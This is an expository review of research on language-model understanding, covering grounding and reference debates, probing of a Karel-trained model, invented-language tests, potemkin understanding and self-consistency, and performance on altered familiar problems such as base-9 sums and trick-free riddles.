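This seems right about people, but referring to someone takes more than copying a name, since a photocopier can copy a name without referring to anyone. A speaker who picks up the name "Peano" normally intends to use it for the person others were talking about. Whether a model does anything equivalent may depend on which kind of meaning is at stake. Millière and Buckner distinguish the standing meaning of an expression from what a speaker intends to communicate by it. Inheritance could explain how a model's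 sentences have a standing meaning in English, but it wouldn't show that the model intends to communicate anything. Bender and Koller's definition of understanding requires more than standing meaning, because the listener must recover the speaker's intent.

Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a model trained on text can have internal states that refer to things in the world. On their account, a state can refer to something if it carries information about that thing and training has favoured it for doing so. Similarly, a fuel gauge is about fuel because its needle varies with the fuel in the tank and someone installed it to do that. They think their account is most plausible for models fine-tuned on human feedback, because people who rate answers compare them with what they know about the world, so training can favour states that track the facts. On this account,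 cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

Whether that is enough depends on the theory. Searle would say a gauge's reading has meaning only for the driver. Someone could also accept the theory but doubt that it applies, because human raters may reward answers that merely sound right. Training would then have favoured states that track what people find convincing.

In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language processing, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) found no definitive reason to think such models could never understand language, and judged that scepticism about future ones might be premature. Pavlick (2023) argues that thought experiments can't settle the question, and that researchers should check whether models' representations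 have the structure that grounding is supposed to provide.

Researchers still disagree in 2026. Bolhuis and colleagues call language models "useless for linguistics". Futrell and Mahowald, who quote that commentary, find it hard to maintain that the best current models don't understand language at all, even if they understand it differently from people. They compare the claim that models trained on strings can represent only strings to the claim that people, who learn language from sounds, can represent only sounds. The comparison works well for grammar but is less convincing for reference, because people who hear "dog" can usually see dogs as well.

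Van Duijn and colleagues take a middle position. They also point out that a model acting as an agent differs from the octopus, because a model that deletes a file and then can't open it gets feedback on its use of the word "delete". But this feedback mostly reaches the model as text, and it changes the model's parameters only if developers use it for further training. As far as they know, nobody has tested whether acting as an agent changes how a model represents words.

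### A model that learned what robot commands do

Programs are good for testing the sceptical argument because what a command does can be stated exactly. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) used a teaching language called Karel, where a robot moves around an 8 × 8 grid with obstacles and markers. Their version had five commands: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick up a marker.

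Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters to predict the next token in 500,000 text examples. Each example showed five starting grids, the five grids that resulted from running a program on them, and then the program itself, with one token for each square or command. The examples never showed a grid partway through a program.

At the end of training, the model wrote a program for each of 10,000 new sets of grids. In 92.4% of cases, the program turned all five starting grids into the right results. The training programs were 6 to 10 commands long and covered at most 4% of the roughly 12.2 million possible programs of those lengths. Some test cases came from programs shorter than any in training.

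The model learned to write plausible programs before it learned to write correct ones. For the first half of training, its output was often repetitive, and at one point it answered every request with nine commands to pick up a marker. Its programs then became much more varied, but three-quarters of the way through training, only about 25% worked. Nearly all the improvement in correctness came in the last quarter.

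To test whether the model kept track of the robot, Jin and Rinard trained probes on the model's activations as it wrote each program. After each command, the probes predicted which way the robot would be facing, how far it would be from its starting point and whether there would be an obstacle in front of it. The researchers scored the probes by the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

A probe could do well here even if the model hadn't learned what any command does. If the activations contained the starting grid and a list of the commands so far, a powerful probe could itself learn to run the program. Jin and Rinard tested for this by changing what the commands meant. Control tasks with random labels wouldn't test for it, because random robot states would also destroy the structure of the program.

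Jin and Rinard tested whether the model's activations held the robot's actual state or only a list of commands. They kept the programs and activations the same but changed what the commands meant. For example, if "turn right" meant "turn left", the program "turn right, move" would take the robot one square to the left of where it started instead of one square to the right. They then trained new probes to predict where the robot would be under the new meanings. If the activations held only the commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones. If they held the robot's state, the new probe should do worse, because it would have to convert that state into the one the new meanings produce.

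One version swapped left and right. Another reassigned all five commands so that, for example, "turn right" meant "move" and "move" meant "turn left".

| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Nonlinear, one layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Nonlinear, two layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe scored lower with the new meanings, which the model had never encountered, than with the original ones. Jin and Rinard conclude that the model had learned part of what the commands do, and that the probes' own learning can't fully explain their scores. But the most powerful probe still scored 76.1% with the new meanings, so much of its 82.3% with the original ones may come from what the probe itself learned.

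The sizes of the gaps are also hard to interpret. When all the commands were reassigned, four of the five made the robot turn, up from two. Its direction therefore changed more often, which probably made the task harder for any probe. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, but it mostly mirrors the robot's path, so a probe could often convert the old state into the new one. That would make the gap small even if the model tracked the robot perfectly. The prompt also included the final grids, which show where the robot ends up under the original meanings. If the model merely carried this information forward, the original probe would benefit more than the others.

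The timing provides better evidence. Early in training, when the model's programs were repetitive, the probes did equally well with the original meanings and with left and right swapped. In the second half of training, the gap between the two results grew as more of the model's programs worked. For the linear probe, the share of correct programs accounted for 87% of the variation in the gap. This is consistent with the model learning what the commands do and using that to write programs, but the explanation based on the final grids is still possible.

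Jin and Rinard also report signs that the model represented the effects of commands it hadn't written yet, but the evidence is thin. Two commands ahead, the best probe scored 77.3%, while assuming that the robot's state wouldn't change scored 75.6%. One command ahead, that assumption beat the probe, 83.9% to 79.2%, though it starts from the robot's true current state, which the probe has to infer. Jin and Rinard didn't edit the model's activations, as researchers did with Othello-GPT, to see whether its programs changed, so the experiment doesn't show directly that the model uses the states the probes found.

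Even so, the model's success at writing programs is relevant to the octopus argument. Bender and Koller thought that a learner would need special equipment to benefit from examples of inputs and outputs. This model learned to write working programs without any, just by predicting the next token in text that contained such examples. But the result doesn't refute their main claim, because they count inputs and outputs as partial grounding and had excluded them from their Java example.

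It also provides little evidence about reference to the physical world. In Karel, the commands and the grids are both text, and the commands don't refer to any robot outside the grid. A model's training data can therefore contain both the commands and what they refer to, whereas the word "bear" refers to an animal, which text can't contain.

### Languages invented for the test

In 2021, Bender and colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that put words together by probability without reference to meaning. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a strong version of this idea, in which surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur together, explain everything a model does. They gave models the rules of invented languages, but no examples. Correct sentences in these languages look nothing like ordinary text.

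They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3. They ran Qwen3 both with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out intermediate steps before answering. Each model attempted each task 50 times. Llama 3 was a base model, meaning it had been trained to predict the next token but not fine-tuned to follow instructions.

One set of tasks tested whether models just repeat whatever is in the prompt. The researchers made a list of letter pairs that are very rare in English. In one task, they included the list in the prompt but told the model to write an ordinary English story. In another, they presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and told the model to write a story in that language. In a third, they left out the list and told the model to write an ordinary story. The table shows the median share of letter pairs in each model's stories that came from the list.

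| Model | No list | List present, English story | List used as a language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3, thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3, not thinking | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

For the first three models, the researchers had removed text that wasn't part of the story. The list alone had a small effect on most models, but an instruction to use it had a far larger one. The exception was Llama 3, whose results with the instruction weren't reliably different from its results with the list alone.

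In another set of tasks, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to every verb in a text and mark it with the ending "-qw". When also told to make the added verb unrelated in meaning to the original, every model chose less similar verbs. This differs from ordinary text, where neighbouring verbs are usually related.

The two hardest tasks required translating from one invented system to another under 15 or more rules. In one task, the endings for past, present and future were "-qw", "-jx" and "-kz" in the first system and "-jx", "-kz" and "-qw" in the second, so a model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. In the other task, the answer consisted mainly of digits and punctuation and shared no characters with the prompt. For instance, the word "two" in the prompt had to become "2" in the answer.

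Zimmerman and colleagues measured how similar each output was to the correct answer, and compared this with how similar random strings were. In the translation task with letters, all the models did better than random strings. This is a weak test because a model could pass it by reusing the right endings in the wrong places. The task with digits is more informative. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 had a median similarity of 0.65 in thinking mode. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0. GPT-4o and Qwen3 without thinking did better than random strings, but OLMo 2 and Llama 3 didn't reliably.

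Qwen3 in thinking mode also produced some translations that matched the answer key exactly. These are the strongest evidence in the study, because it is hard to see how a model could satisfy so many unfamiliar rules by following common sequences of words. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers, and found only one, in unrelated contexts. Memorisation therefore seems unlikely, although nobody outside the companies that trained GPT-4o and Qwen3 can check all of the models' training data.

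So at least some models can apply rules they have only read about, even where the rules conflict with the patterns of ordinary text. Zimmerman and colleagues present this as proof that the ability exists, not that it is reliable or amounts to human understanding. The results are weaker evidence about what next-token prediction on text can teach, because the models that did best had all received further training, and Qwen3's success with digits depended on writing out its steps. Llama 3, the closest to a pure text predictor, showed the least sign of following the rules, although it did better than random strings in one translation task.

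The study can't show that the models' words refer to anything. In every task, the correct output depended only on the text of the prompt and general knowledge of English. A model could translate "Mary" correctly in both systems without any connection to a person called Mary. Bender and Koller already accept that a system might translate well without understanding, so these results are compatible with their view. The results are evidence against the claim that models can only recombine familiar phrases, which is what some people mean by "stochastic parrot".

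### What depends on a theory of meaning

Experiments can settle much of this dispute. They can show whether a model trained only on text gives useful advice about a situation unlike any in its training data, whether its representations of colour words are related to one another as the colours are in human perception, and whether those relations affect its output. They could also show whether learning from the results of its own actions changes how the model represents words.

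Researchers could also test Harnad's idea that a few grounded symbols can support the rest. They could connect a model trained only on text to a camera, teach it the names of a few objects, and then test whether it recognises other objects whose names it has seen only in text. If it could do this after ten labelled photographs but an untrained model needed ten thousand, text would have taught the first model most of what it needed.

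Everyone in the dispute could accept that result and still disagree about what the model's words meant before it had a camera. Someone who identifies meaning with conceptual role would say that the words already had most of their meaning. Harnad's view suggests that the photographs supplied it. Mandelkern and Linzen could say that the words referred to things all along, because the people who wrote the text were referring to them. Mollo and Millière would ask what the model's internal states did that led training to favour them. Bender and Koller would ask whether the model could recover what a speaker intended. Pragmatists such as Leyton-Brown and Shoham would ask nothing further once the model answered questions well enough.

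More data about the model wouldn't decide between these theories, but we can compare what they imply about people. If people could refer only to things they had direct contact with, almost nobody could refer to the mathematician Peano. If meaning consisted only of relations between words, someone who had read everything about colours but never seen one would have nothing left to learn about the word "red". Some philosophers accept that conclusion, and others reject the theory because of it.

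## Models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it

Many tests of language models use questions from exams written for humans, such as university entrance and medical exams. People then take a high score as a sign of understanding, as they would for a student. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines what would have to be true for this inference to hold.

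### Keystones and potemkins

An exam can include only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams still work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few regular ways. A haiku, for example, has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake.

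They define an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that marks each possible definition or example as valid (1) or invalid (0). Call the correct interpretation *c*, and the set of interpretations that people actually hold *H*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* that only a person with the correct interpretation would get right:

if *f* is in *H* and *f*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *c*.

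Suppose people held only three views of the haiku: that it is a 5-7-5 poem, a 5-8-5 poem, or any poem with three lines. A correct answer about the syllable pattern would rule out both mistaken views, so that one question would be a keystone. Suppose a model answers "5-7-5" but accepts a 5-8-5 poem as a haiku. Nobody who held one of the three views would give both answers. The model has answered the keystone question correctly without understanding the concept, and its error about the poem is called a potemkin, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend.

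Exams for people are therefore valid for models if models have no misunderstandings that people don't also have. Without this condition, a high score on a random sample of exam questions doesn't guarantee that a model will use the concept correctly outside the exam.

### Defining and using 32 concepts

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models to define each one, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

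- classify examples, such as deciding whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme);
- generate examples under constraints, such as a theme or a word to include;
- edit examples, for instance by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

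The potemkin rate is based on the share of wrong answers about concepts that the model had defined correctly.

| Task | Potemkin rate | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying | 0.55 | about 72% |
| Generating | 0.40 | 60% |
| Editing | 0.40 | 60% |

The first row looks odd because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate for classifying. Guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right, so a doubled rate of 1 means no better than guessing. Anyone who reads the doubled rate as the share of mistakes will overestimate how many the models made. But doubling is a fair way to compare a model with guessing, since 72% accuracy is less than halfway from 50% to 100%. The rates for generating and editing are ordinary error rates.

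Some of these errors may have little to do with the concept. The average rate for generating examples was about 0.16 for psychological biases but 0.71 for game theory, where the constraints were demanding. One task was to write a 3 × 3 table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, in which no player can do better without another doing worse. Someone who understands Pareto optimality could easily get that wrong. In the classification task for biases, models labeled posts from a Reddit forum, and the right answer was the majority view of three psychologists, who could reasonably disagree.

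Errors about haikus and rhymes are also hard to interpret, because these forms depend on sounds and a language model receives tokens. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that models miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry" because of the tokens, so the mistake doesn't show that they lack a more general ability. Tokens could also explain errors about syllables, but they wouldn't explain the errors about game theory.

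### Would people do better?

One objection is that people can also define concepts they can't apply. A student who memorised the definition of a Nash equilibrium for an exam may be unable to find one. If this is common, a correct definition isn't proof of understanding even in people, and the results show only that asking for definitions is a poor test. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to people, so we don't know how the models' failure rates compare with those of people who define the concepts equally well.

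The researchers reply that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes, and they give examples. Many readers will agree about those examples, but the researchers chose them to illustrate the point.

They also simulated longer keystones, which required a model to define the concept and classify several examples correctly. A model that passed was counted as understanding the concept if it got ten more classifications right. Lengthening the keystone improved the results only modestly. The longer keystone is a useful check because a student who had merely memorised the definition would probably fail it. But ten out of ten is a strict standard. If errors are independent, a model that is right 72% of the time would meet it about 4% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time would meet it only 60% of the time. The longer test also lacks a human comparison.

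Other researchers have compared models' mistakes with people's. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. When the smallest model answered wrongly, 51.6% of its answers were the wrong option that students chose most often. For the largest model, the figure was 59.3%. Picking among the wrong options at random would give 33%. Models' mistakes resemble students' mistakes, but not closely enough to assume that an exam designed around students will catch them all. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and models were inconsistent in similar ways in everyday causal reasoning, which is a reason not to assume that people's potemkin rate would have been near zero.

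Psychologists have a formal version of the condition that Mancoridis and colleagues describe. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving models human tests, calls it measurement invariance. A simple model of a test item is

score = baseline + weight × ability + noise.

A test item measures the same thing in two groups only if its baseline score and its weight, meaning how much the score rises with understanding, are the same in both. Suppose the item asks for a definition of the sunk cost fallacy. Students who understand the idea better may give much better definitions, so the weight is high for them. A language model may have read the definition thousands of times, which would give it a high baseline and a weight near zero. It would then score well whether or not it could recognise the fallacy in a new story.

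### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misapplies a concept may have a consistent but mistaken idea of it, like a person who thinks haikus follow a 5-8-5 syllable pattern, or it may apply conflicting ideas at different times. To find out which, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write five examples and five non-examples of each concept, then asked the same model in a separate query whether each item was an example.

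The incoherence score is the share of disagreements, again doubled. It averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini, which disagreed with itself about 1.5% of the time, to 0.64 for GPT-4o, which did so about 32% of the time. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, slightly worse than guessing. Conflicting ideas therefore partly explain why some models misapply concepts. They can't explain much for DeepSeek-R1, which had an incoherence score of only 0.04 but a potemkin rate of 0.52 for editing.

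Low incoherence doesn't mean that a model is right, since someone who always wrote and accepted 5-8-5 haikus would have a score of 0.

### Is the lower bound really one?

Mancoridis and colleagues also designed a test that needs no human graders. After answering an exam question correctly, the model writes five related questions, answers them, and grades its own answers in separate queries. Because a model could do well by approving everything, it also has to write versions of its answers with a subtle error, which it should then reject. The score is twice the share of unexpected grades. It averaged 0.62, so about 31% of the grades were unexpected.

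The researchers call this a lower bound on the potemkin rate. When the model rejects an answer that it had tried to get right, it misapplied the concept either in answering, if the answer is wrong, or in grading, if the answer is right. The test misses wrong answers that the model approves, so the true rate should be higher.

This argument doesn't cover the answers with planted errors. A model could answer 100 questions correctly, plant a subtle error in a copy of each answer, and then approve all 200 answers. Half its grades would be unexpected, so its score would be 1, the same as guessing. But it would only have failed to notice small errors, which people who understand a subject often miss too. The model may also have changed an answer without making it wrong, in which case it would be right to approve it.

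An answer might also be rejected for reasons other than misunderstanding. The grading instructions tell the model to approve an answer only if it is "completely correct", including the reasoning, so a strict grader might reject a good answer over one loose phrase. A badly written question may have no clear answer. The 31% is therefore a lower bound on how often something went wrong between writing the question and grading the answer, but the argument doesn't establish it as a lower bound on misunderstanding.

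The two self-grading tests also rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the second-highest incoherence score but the best score on the automatic test (0.36). Gemini 2.0 Flash had a low incoherence score (0.09) but the worst score on the automatic test (0.86). If both tests measured how well a model understands concepts, their rankings should be more alike.

### Self-consistency in newer models

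The models in the 2025 paper date from 2024 and early 2025. A follow-up, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts with 12 kinds of test. In each test, a model produces something with a certain property and later judges whether it has that property. The scores are adjusted for guessing, so 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

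The models averaged 0.89 when judging their own valid examples of a concept and 0.67 when judging their own invalid ones. On the 2025 paper's scale, these are incoherence scores of 0.11 and 0.33, which average 0.22, the same as before. GPT-5.2 is close to that average, with 0.86 on valid examples and 0.69 on invalid ones.

The 2025 and 2026 tests used different concepts and prompts, so their results don't show that nothing improved between those years. GPT-4o, the least coherent model in the first paper, had almost perfect agreement on several of the new tests that involve examples and properties, so the scores evidently depend a lot on the details of the test.

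Agreement was lowest when a model had to give a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning and then judge whether the reasoning was incomplete. It averaged −0.08, about the same as guessing. The models either left out too little or didn't notice what was missing.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared these scores with a set of medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed. The more self-consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy on medical exam questions. But within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes about it, so the finding rests on differences among a handful of models.

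A tendency to say yes could explain part of this result. In many of the tests, "yes" counts as agreement, so a model that says yes to most questions would look consistent and might also accept a bad medical conclusion. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from consistent use of a concept. Either way, developers who choose the most self-consistent model won't necessarily get the most reliable one.

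Research hasn't shown whether producing answers or judging them is the better sign of understanding. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) found that models could outdo people at producing text and images but did worse than people at choosing between candidates or answering questions about the results. *UQ* (2025) found that on very hard questions, models' ability to check answers grew faster than their ability to produce them, though the trend was noisy. A training method in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) raised the correlation between the two skills by up to 27 percentage points over the best earlier method, without making the models worse at judging.

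### Knowledge that a model doesn't use

Some of the clearest gaps between knowing a concept and using it appear in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. *SimpleToM* (2024) introduced short stories in which someone lacks a piece of information. For example, a shopper might pick up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. In separate questions, the model must say whether the shopper knows the milk is sour and whether the shopper will buy it.

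Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, gave these stories to three small open models. Llama 3.1 8B was right 99.4% of the time about what people knew, but only 28.9% about what they would do. Each question had two options, so a score this far below 50% suggests a systematic error, such as predicting what the shopper would do if they knew about the milk.

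Reminding the model of the person's state of mind raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%. Much of the original failure therefore came from the model not using information it could supply when asked, though 63.2% is still not far above guessing. Giving it solved examples instead of the reminder raised this accuracy to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy at judging people's actions from 26.2% to 14.0%. Saxena and colleagues caution that such gains don't prove the model had all the necessary knowledge from the start.

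Letting a model write out its reasoning can have a similar effect to a reminder. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models recognised that a task needed an external tool and then used one. It measured the gap between the two as the percentage of cases where a model recognised the need but didn't act on it, minus the percentage where the reverse happened. The gap was 42.58 points for the ordinary version of Qwen3-235B and 1.96 points for the version that reasons first.

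*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) argues that language models have separate pathways for explaining a procedure and performing it, and that nothing automatically connects them. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 when it had added the numbers another way, which fits that account. But if the separation were complete, reminders and written reasoning shouldn't help as much as they do. A model seems able to connect the two by writing out what it knows and then working from that text.

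*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave models definitions of technical terms, some of them deliberately falsified. No model caught the error in 69 of the false definitions. Sometimes a model noted a possible flaw while reasoning but accepted the definition anyway. In other cases, reasoning seemed to hurt, because the model filled in a missing phrase from its own knowledge and overlooked the gap. People would also find some of these changes hard to spot.

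*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) found that, when making cancer treatment decisions, recent models had the right option in their reasoning but didn't commit to it in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest rate because it committed to an answer more readily, often to the wrong one, so a low rate isn't necessarily a good sign.

### When the explanation is the better evidence

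In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) compared models' explanations with their answers on 480 puzzles, for which they also had data from people. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to state the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models received the grids either as images or as tables of numbers, with one number for each colour.

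OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles when it received them as tables of numbers and had access to programming tools. People, who saw images, solved 73%. But o3 gave a rule that was wrong or missed the intended idea for about 27% of its correct grids, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the objects by size, then by the arbitrary number that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. This proxy rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid.

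The comparison with people is imperfect. People never saw the tables of numbers, which might have led them to take similar shortcuts. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers.

The models did much worse with images, but their rules were right more often than their grids. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles and produced the right grid for 29.2%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. A correct rule followed by a wrong grid looks like a potemkin as Mancoridis and colleagues define it. But the models often misjudged the size of the grid, so at least some of these errors probably came from misreading the image rather than misunderstanding the rule.

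A stated rule is useful evidence only if it matches what the model does. Beger and colleagues found that the grid followed from the stated rule in over 90% of the cases they checked, whether or not the grid was correct. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) reports a similar result for GPT-4, which learned to sort objects from examples and then described rules that were highly consistent with the ones it appeared to be using. In these tasks, the model had to work out a new rule from a few examples, so it couldn't just repeat a definition from its training text. That may be why its explanations matched its behaviour better than they did for haikus and Nash equilibria.

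## Familiar problems with one detail changed

A language model's training text contains many riddles, puzzles and exam questions along with their answers. To test whether a model recalls these answers or works them out, researchers change a detail so that the problem has a different answer but requires the same reasoning. A model that works out the answer should do about as well as before, while one that recalls it will give the old answer.

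### Addition in base 9

In base 10, 27 + 62 = 89. Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. Addition works the same way, except that you carry when a column reaches nine instead of ten. Here 7 + 2 is nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 is also nine, so you write 0 and carry 1 again, which gives 100. Converted to base 10, the two numbers are 25 and 56, and their sum is 81, which is written 100 in base 9.

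The comparison is fair only if the new version is about as hard as the old one. Adding two random digits produces a carry 44% of the time in base 9 and 45% of the time in base 10, so carrying is no more common in base 9. The choice of sums also matters because some have the same answer in both bases. For example, 12 + 34 is 46 in both, so a model that ignored the instruction to use base 9 would still get it right.

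*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 11 such tasks, one of which was addition in other bases. In another, models had to follow programs in a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. In a third, the researchers swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops in chess and asked whether an opening was legal.

A model that answers 89 when asked to add 27 and 62 in base 9 may have overlooked the instruction to use base 9. Wu and colleagues therefore added control questions, such as which number follows 18. The answer is 20 in base 9 but 19 in base 10. A good control question is much easier than the task and has a different answer under the new conditions. If a model says that 20 follows 18 but still gives 89 as the sum, it has understood the change and failed to apply it to the addition.

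GPT-4 got over 95% of the base-10 sums right but under 20% of the base-9 sums, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. All four models in the study did worse on the altered tasks, though usually better than chance. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 school maths problems into templates and filled each one 50 times with new names and numbers. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was above the middle of the range of scores on the new versions, possibly because the originals were in the training text. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, though GPT-4o's score hardly fell. Adding a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered scores far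 more, by up to 65%.

The fall in average scores is better evidence of fragile reasoning than the variation between the 50 versions, which Mirzadeh and colleagues also cited. One model's best and worst scores were about 15 points apart, but each version had only 100 problems. A model with a fixed 80% chance of solving each problem would show a gap of about 18 points by luck alone.

### Riddles without the trick

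These models are now old, but *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to newer ones. The researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Sunday, stays for one night and leaves on Sunday. The explanation is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version, the cowboy leaves on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday comes after Sunday.

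The other changes were similar. In one riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish, so they can be four people. In another riddle, the thing that has keys but can't open locks is a piano. Changing "can't" to "can" makes a locksmith a possible answer.

The researchers asked nine models each of the 60 questions ten times, requesting one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also gave 100 people six questions each, three of each kind. Another language model graded the models' answers, and its grades agreed well with a person's on a sample of 240. For some questions, the researchers accepted alternative answers that made logical sense.

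| | Genuine riddles right | Altered riddles right | Looked for a trick in altered riddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 63.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 41.8% |
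| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 36.0% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 11.6% |

The models' figures in the last column are statistical estimates for a typical riddle. The models' average error rate was 15.1% on the genuine riddles and 49.3% on the altered ones. People's error rate was 49.5% on the genuine riddles and 19.5% on the altered ones.

The models and people also made different kinds of errors. In 90.8% of their errors on altered riddles, the models had answered as if there were a trick. When people got a genuine riddle wrong, 57.6% of their errors came from taking it literally. In the rest, they had looked for a trick and settled on one that didn't work.

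Memorisation seems to be part of the cause. To measure recall, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a right answer were 43% higher for the original and 24% lower for the altered version.

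A model can know a riddle and still avoid the mistake, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro remembered as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but got more than twice as many of the altered ones right. It also did better than people on both kinds of question. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that current models lack the flexibility to choose a way of reasoning that suits the problem, but Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception.

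The comparison with people also has two weaknesses. The researchers excluded answers from people who already knew the riddle, but kept the models' answers to riddles the models could recite. They excluded only eight answers, so few participants seem to have known the riddles. Someone who had heard the horse riddle many times might also give the old answer. Each person also saw both kinds of question in one sitting and could notice that some had no trick, whereas the models saw each question separately.

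None of the models ran in thinking mode, so they might do better with time to work through the question.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Even a right answer to an altered problem may come from the wrong rule. In the early 1900s, a horse named Clever Hans seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof. He was reacting to the questioner's small movements, and he failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses such a horse in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition and could adapt methods that psychologists use with babies and animals.

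Mitchell's group asked models for their rules as well as their answers in the visual puzzles where o3 narrowly outscored people. Beger and colleagues classified a rule as intended if it used the idea the puzzle was designed to test, unintended if it fitted all the examples in some other way, and incorrect if it didn't fit them. The table shows the rules behind correct answers when the models received the grids as numbers and could use programming tools.

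| | Puzzles solved | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclear or missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers therefore rested on unintended or incorrect rules about as often as o3's did (27%), and Claude Sonnet 4's did so less often (19%). The figure of 7% for people is uncertain because some of their rules were unclear or missing (last column). If none of those rules was the intended one, the figure would be 26%, almost the same as for o3. If they matched the intended rule as often as the rest did, it would be about 9%. The second assumption seems more realistic, but the data can't confirm it.

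In one puzzle, the solver sees a row of colours, each represented by a number, and has to return the one in the middle. o3 gave that rule. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the numbers that occurred least often, sort them and return the second smallest. This fitted every example and gave the right answer for the new grid, but it could fail if the colours were numbered differently.

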